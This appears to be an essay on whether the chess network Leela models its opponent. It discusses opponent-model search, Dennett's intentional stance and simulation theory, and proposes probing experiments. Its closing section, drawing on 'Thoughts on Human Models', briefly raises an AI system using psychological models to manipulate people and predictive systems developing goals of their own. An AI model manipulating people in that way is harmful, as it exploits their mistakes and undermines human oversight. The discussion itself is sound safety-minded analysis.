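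Suppose, however, that the reply worth +5 wins a pawn at once but loses Black's queen two moves later, and White knows that this opponent always takes free pawns. Against this opponent, B is worth +5 and A is worth at most +2, so White should play B, although it would be a mistake against a good player.

White doesn't need to be certain. If Black answers A correctly but takes the pawn after B with probability q, then B is worth

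(1 − q) × (−1) + q × 5 = 6q − 1,

which is more than +1 whenever q is above one third.

A player that relies on self-prediction might also choose B. If White's network would take the pawn when playing Black, it will predict that every opponent takes it. It will then play B even against a world champion and end up with −1. Choosing B therefore shows that a player has a model of the opponent only if the choice changes when the opponent does.

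### Search programs that use knowledge of the opponent

In the early 1990s, two research groups independently designed search programs that can choose moves like B. Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1993) describe an opponent by how it evaluates positions. Their method accounts for the opponent's errors and may pick moves that are not optimal under minimax. They also found that an impetuous opponent has the same disadvantage as one who searches less deeply. The player who takes the pawn in the example could be either, since the queen is lost only later.

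Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M∗ Algorithm*, point out that a minimax program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert. They define a player as a strategy and a model of the opponent. That model is itself a player, so it can contain a model of the first player. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, describe the model as the opponent's evaluation function plus the opponent's own model of the player. Their program uses the model to simulate the opponent's search and predict the reply, which may not be the worst one for the player.

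Using an opponent model makes the search slower. A minimax program can stop examining a move once it finds one reply strong enough to rule the move out. With an opponent model, the program generally has to keep looking, because the opponent may not choose that reply. Carmel and Markovitch proved a condition under which skipping branches is still safe.

In a 2003 thesis on these methods, Donkers gives an example with five matches. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can win by starting with one match. All three replies then lose against correct play, so minimax scores them equally. But if the second player knows that the first never takes three, the second player can win by removing one match. Three matches are left, the first player takes one or two, and the second player takes the rest.

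Knowledge of an opponent can also be a single number. Donkers describes a 1983 model by Reibman and Ballard in which the opponent's chance of choosing the reply ranked r is proportional to (1 − P)^(r − 1). At P = 1 the opponent never errs, and as P approaches 0 the replies become equally likely. In the tree above, this gives the following values:

| P | Chance of the wrong reply | Value of A | Value of B |
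|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 1.44 | 1.67 |

White's best choice changes from A to B when P falls below one third, although the position is the same throughout.

Donkers notes that nobody had yet used opponent-model search in a tournament program. The closest case was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its team worked with grandmasters who studied Kasparov's games and added knowledge of his style.

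Carmel and Markovitch wrote in 1994 that minimax assumes the opponent uses the same strategy as the player, and in 1996 that it assumes the player knows nothing about how the opponent decides. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how far the program searches. If it searches every line to the end of the game, the +1 for move A is guaranteed without any assumption about Black. If it stops early and estimates the value of the last positions, it finds the reply that is best according to its own estimates, which a different opponent might not share.

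Leela cannot search to the end of the game in one pass, so any "best reply" it encodes is an estimate. That estimate will usually match a self-prediction, the move Leela would play from the opponent's side. The two differ when the estimated best move is better or worse than the one Leela would play.

### Choosing a reply for the other side's goal

One argument that Leela models another player is that finding the best reply depends on the opponent's goal. While choosing a move for White, the network has to favour replies that are good for Black. If it treated Black as trying to help White, as in a helpmate, it would often predict a different reply.

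Finding Black's best reply takes very little information about Black, because chess is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Donkers's formal definition, a single function gives the score for both players, with the sign reversed for the second. A network that can estimate how good a position is for White can therefore use that estimate alone to rank Black's replies by how much they help Black.

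Finding a worst-case calculation (a minimum) in Leela's activations would not show that Leela represents an opponent who wants something. An engineer who designs a bridge for the strongest likely wind does the same calculation without attributing any aims to the wind. The worst case is a good prediction in chess because Black does have an aim, but it is a poor forecast of the weather.

### Dennett's chess computer

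Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gives a philosophical argument for the opposite conclusion. He considers how a person could predict a chess computer's moves. In principle, the person could trace its physical processes or follow its program step by step, but the best chess computers were already too complex for either. The person can instead predict its move by working out which move is most rational, given the computer's goals, the rules and the information it has.

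Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance attributes information and goals to the computer, and Dennett considers it a small step to call these beliefs and desires. It makes no difference whether the computer "really" has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whatever the information and goals are called. Dennett calls anything that can be predicted this way an intentional system, relative to whoever is making the predictions.

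If a person who predicts a chess player's best move is attributing beliefs and goals to that player, then a network like Leela that predicts the best reply seems to do so too. Dennett argues that the person's prediction is also a calculation, so the objection that Leela only calculates is weak.

When Dennett predicts a chess computer's move, he can take into account facts about that particular opponent. For example, his prediction may depend on whether the computer has information about his weaknesses, such as being unable to see four moves ahead or being too fond of exchanging knights for bishops. A player who predicts moves this way also starts with a high opinion of the computer's rationality and lowers it if the computer plays badly.

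In Leela's games, Black always wants to win. Chess is also a game of perfect information, so both players see the whole board and neither can have a false belief about where the pieces are because something was hidden. A network could represent Black's beliefs about the position separately from the position itself, but it would gain nothing because the two would always match in training.

Opponents still differ in skill, so the philosopher Stephen Stich's criticism of Dennett is useful here. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) objects that an ideally rational system cannot make mistakes in reasoning, while people constantly explain one another's behaviour by such mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives too little change, Stich would first think that the boy isn't yet good at arithmetic. It would be odd to conclude that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he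 wants to cheat.

Taking the pawn in reply to move B is a mistake of the same kind. Black sees every piece and wants to win, but fails to work out what happens next. A player who always expects the best reply can never predict this mistake. So even if predicting the best reply counts as attributing beliefs and goals in Dennett's sense, it leaves out much of what people normally do when they try to understand each other.

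Stich also stresses that calling something an intentional system implies nothing about how it works inside. Dennett imagines two robots that behave like a woman named Mary, one with internal processes modelled closely on hers and the other with a quite different program. Attributing the same beliefs and desires to both robots predicts their actions equally well. Likewise, two chess networks could reject the same losing moves, one by encoding each reply and the other by following rules about exposed pieces. Dennett's argument may justify saying that either network anticipates its opponent, but it cannot establish what Leela's activations represent.

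### Reusing one's own way of choosing moves

Another argument is about how Leela might predict the reply. Simulation theory is the view that people predict others by imagining themselves in the same situation and deciding what they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who imagines being in her opponent's place, decides on a move, and attributes that decision to the opponent. According to theory-theory, the main rival view, people instead rely on an implicit theory of how minds work.

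The full engine does something very similar when it turns the board around, but Leela's network cannot do this in a single pass. It could still use some of the same computation for both sides. For example, the attention heads that follow knight moves might work for both players' knights, but Jenner and colleagues tested these heads only on the player's own future move.

Whether partly separate machinery would count as simulation is disputed. Under the encyclopedia's definition, one mental state simulates another if the two are similar and the same type of mechanism produces both. The philosopher Jane Heal objects to the requirement about mechanisms. She imagines a mind with one mechanism for real decisions and another for imagined ones, both working on the same principles. If Leela learned a second mechanism for opposing pieces that copied the way it chooses its own moves, it would be much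 like Heal's example, and the encyclopedia's definition would not count it as simulation.

Even if a network did reuse its own move-choosing mechanism to find the opponent's reply, that would not be enough to show that it models another player. The encyclopedia distinguishes simulation from mindreading, the ability to represent other people's mental states, and notes that simulation could exist without playing any part in it. A chess network could likewise find a strong reply this way without representing that anyone else will choose it.

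Gordon's *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025) offers probably the best reason to call self-prediction an early form of modelling another player. Gordon suggests that the brain begins by using the same facts to plan its own actions and to interpret other people's. If a woman steps aside to avoid a puddle, the puddle explains her action, and the brain doesn't need to represent her belief about it. On this account, the brain separates its own view from hers only when something goes wrong, such as a failed prediction. Gordon compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the differences.

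If Leela predicts the opponent's move by reusing its own way of choosing, this would resemble Gordon's starting point. But Leela doesn't make the correction that follows. When an opponent ignores a threat that Leela would have answered, Leela's weights stay the same, and it keeps no record of having expected a different move. Failed predictions do change the weights during training, but those changes then apply to every opponent.

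Training also favors encoding a better reply than the one Leela would choose. An earlier network played Leela's training games with the help of a search program, and that combination probably plays better than Leela does in a single pass. Where the two would choose different replies, predicting the stronger player's reply would help Leela match its training targets. Leela could still learn to predict its own reply as an approximation that takes less computation, since the two choices agree in many positions.

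### Past boards as a clue to the opponent

The original Leela network's input includes seven past boards, which are one possible source of evidence about the opponent. They show the opponent's last four moves, and a blunder among them may mean the opponent is weak.

However, there are simpler reasons to include this history. As Donkers points out, games such as chess limit how often a position may repeat, so earlier positions are part of the game's state. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's last move may also make it easier to find current threats. Neither use requires estimating the opponent's skill.

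Jenner and colleagues tried replacing the past boards with zeros, with copies of the current board, and with an invented sequence that was legal but arbitrary. Leela's output hardly changed in most positions, apart from the occasional large effects described earlier. The version of Leela trained to work without past boards solved their puzzles as well as the original and matched it in head-to-head games. The researchers also report informally that some attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to do the same job in this version.

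Equal strength does not rule out an opponent model in the original network. The puzzles have a single best move whoever the opponent is, and in the direct games both sides were strong. An opponent model would be most useful against weak players, which neither test included.

A better reason to doubt that the original has such a model is that it would have been of little use in the training games. In AlphaZero-style self-play, the same network and search program play both sides, and bad moves happen mainly because the program picks moves partly at random, so a blunder three moves ago is very little help in predicting whether the next move will be another. Some games might come from weaker stages of a training run, but both sides would be weaker in those games.

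The retrained copy does not receive past boards, so if two opponents reach exactly the same position, it receives the same input and must produce the same activations. It therefore predicts the same reply for a beginner and a world champion. The current board may hold some clues about how well both sides have played, such as a missing queen, but those clues are identical for the two opponents. Most of the evidence on encoded replies comes from this copy, so those results cannot be evidence of a model that distinguishes one player from another in the same position.

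By contrast, Maia-3 receives both players' ratings and can predict different moves for a beginner and an expert in the same position.

### Tests that would separate the three

The existing puzzles are poorly suited to telling these possibilities apart because the researchers selected them for predictable replies. In such positions, the best reply is usually also the move that Leela would play and that most opponents would choose. Better tests would use positions where these three moves differ.

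| Test position | Best reply | Self-prediction | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela would play the wrong reply | Encodes the right reply | Encodes the wrong reply | Depends on the opponent |
| Two replies are equally good | Favours neither | Favours Leela's own choice | Depends on the opponent |
| Past boards show a weak opponent | No change | No change | Shifts towards weaker replies |

The first test could use positions from forgotten puzzles, where Leela's final output is wrong. Taking back the last move makes the puzzle's solution the opponent's best reply, as in the proposed test with a single refutation.

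In the mate example from the forgotten puzzles, Black wins by capturing on f1 with the queen, but Leela prefers to retreat the queen to c8. A probe that predicts Black's reply before White's last move could therefore predict either the best reply, on f1, or the reply Leela would choose, on c8. Researchers would first have to train the probe on other positions, where Leela's choice for the opponent is also the best reply, because otherwise the probe might learn to prefer one kind of answer.

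If the probe predicted f1, Leela would be encoding a better reply than it would play. This could happen if the late preference for safe moves affects only Leela's own moves. A prediction of c8 would be harder to interpret, because Leela might be computing the best reply incorrectly. Researchers could check this by comparing Leela with another network of similar strength that makes different mistakes. If the probe on Leela followed Leela's mistakes much more closely than the other network's, self-prediction would be the better explanation.

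Running the probe on every layer would also help. When Leela itself chooses Black's move, the capture on f1 is the top move until late in the network, where the retreat overtakes it. A similar switch in the encoded reply would suggest that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms for both sides.

Positions with two equally good replies offer a simpler test. The rules do not favour either one, as with the three losing replies in the match game, but Leela may strongly prefer one of them when it plays that side. A probe that consistently found the reply Leela prefers would suggest self-prediction. The researchers would need to check that Leela rates the two replies equally, since it might prefer one because it wrongly rates the other as worse.

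To test for an opponent model, researchers would need the original network and two histories that end on the same board, with the same last move and the same repetition and fifty-move counts. The opponent's earlier moves should be sensible in one history, while in the other the opponent leaves a piece where the player could have taken it for nothing, then moves it away. The current position should offer a choice, like the one between A and B, between a safe move and a trap that works only if the opponent errs.

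If Leela has an opponent model, a history of careless play by the opponent should make Leela favour the trap more and shift the encoded reply towards the error. Unusual histories sometimes change Leela's output for unknown reasons, so the experiment also needs histories in which the player was careless instead. A network that only responded to strange play, by either side, would react to both kinds of history. Given how Leela was trained, there will probably be no consistent effect, but a clear effect only when the opponent was careless would be strong evidence for an opponent model.

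### Building AI without models of humans

The difference between a best reply and an opponent model matters for proposals to build AI systems that do not model people. The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for more research on such systems. It mainly discusses models that learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of, but it also covers models of other aspects of human thinking and behaviour.

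One concern in the essay is that human models make a system's work harder to check. For example, a system that designs a city's transport network and has learned what people approve of may produce a plan that looks good to reviewers but works badly. A plan that looks good is more likely to be good if the system knows only about transport. Another concern is manipulation, because a system with a good psychological model of people can work out which mistakes they are likely to make.

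The trap in move B is a small example of that second concern, since White chooses it only because White expects this particular opponent to make a mistake. A player who assumes the opponent will make the best reply plays A. A system can therefore anticipate an opponent's moves without the knowledge that makes manipulation easier. Leela learned from games between programs, so it had little opportunity to learn how people in particular make mistakes. People can also check its moves with a search program instead of relying on their own impression of them.

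To judge whether a system models people, designers would do better to test whether its predictions change with evidence about a particular person, or reproduce mistakes typical of people. A rule that treated every encoded reply as a model of a person would exclude systems trained on two-player games even if they had learned nothing about human psychology.

Leaving out human data does not remove every concern in the essay. According to the essay, even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who made them. Similarly, if BT4's further training on Lichess puzzles taught it to expect a tactic in every position, it learned how Lichess selects puzzles rather than a fact about chess.

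The essay also warns that a system trained to predict goal-directed reasoners might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though it describes the added risk as small. A network that predicts strong chess moves is also predicting goal-directed play, whether its training games came from people or programs. But encoding one good reply is very different from having a part with its own goals, and the experiments on Leela did not look for such a part.

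Chess also makes it unusually easy to plan without knowing the other player, because the rules define every possible reply and the opponent is trying to make the player lose. If a system plans a new transport network for a city, the residents can respond in far more ways, and most of them are not trying to make the network fail. Planning for the worst response would mean assuming that nobody would use the trains. To produce a useful plan, the system needs an estimate of what people will actually do, which is a human model.
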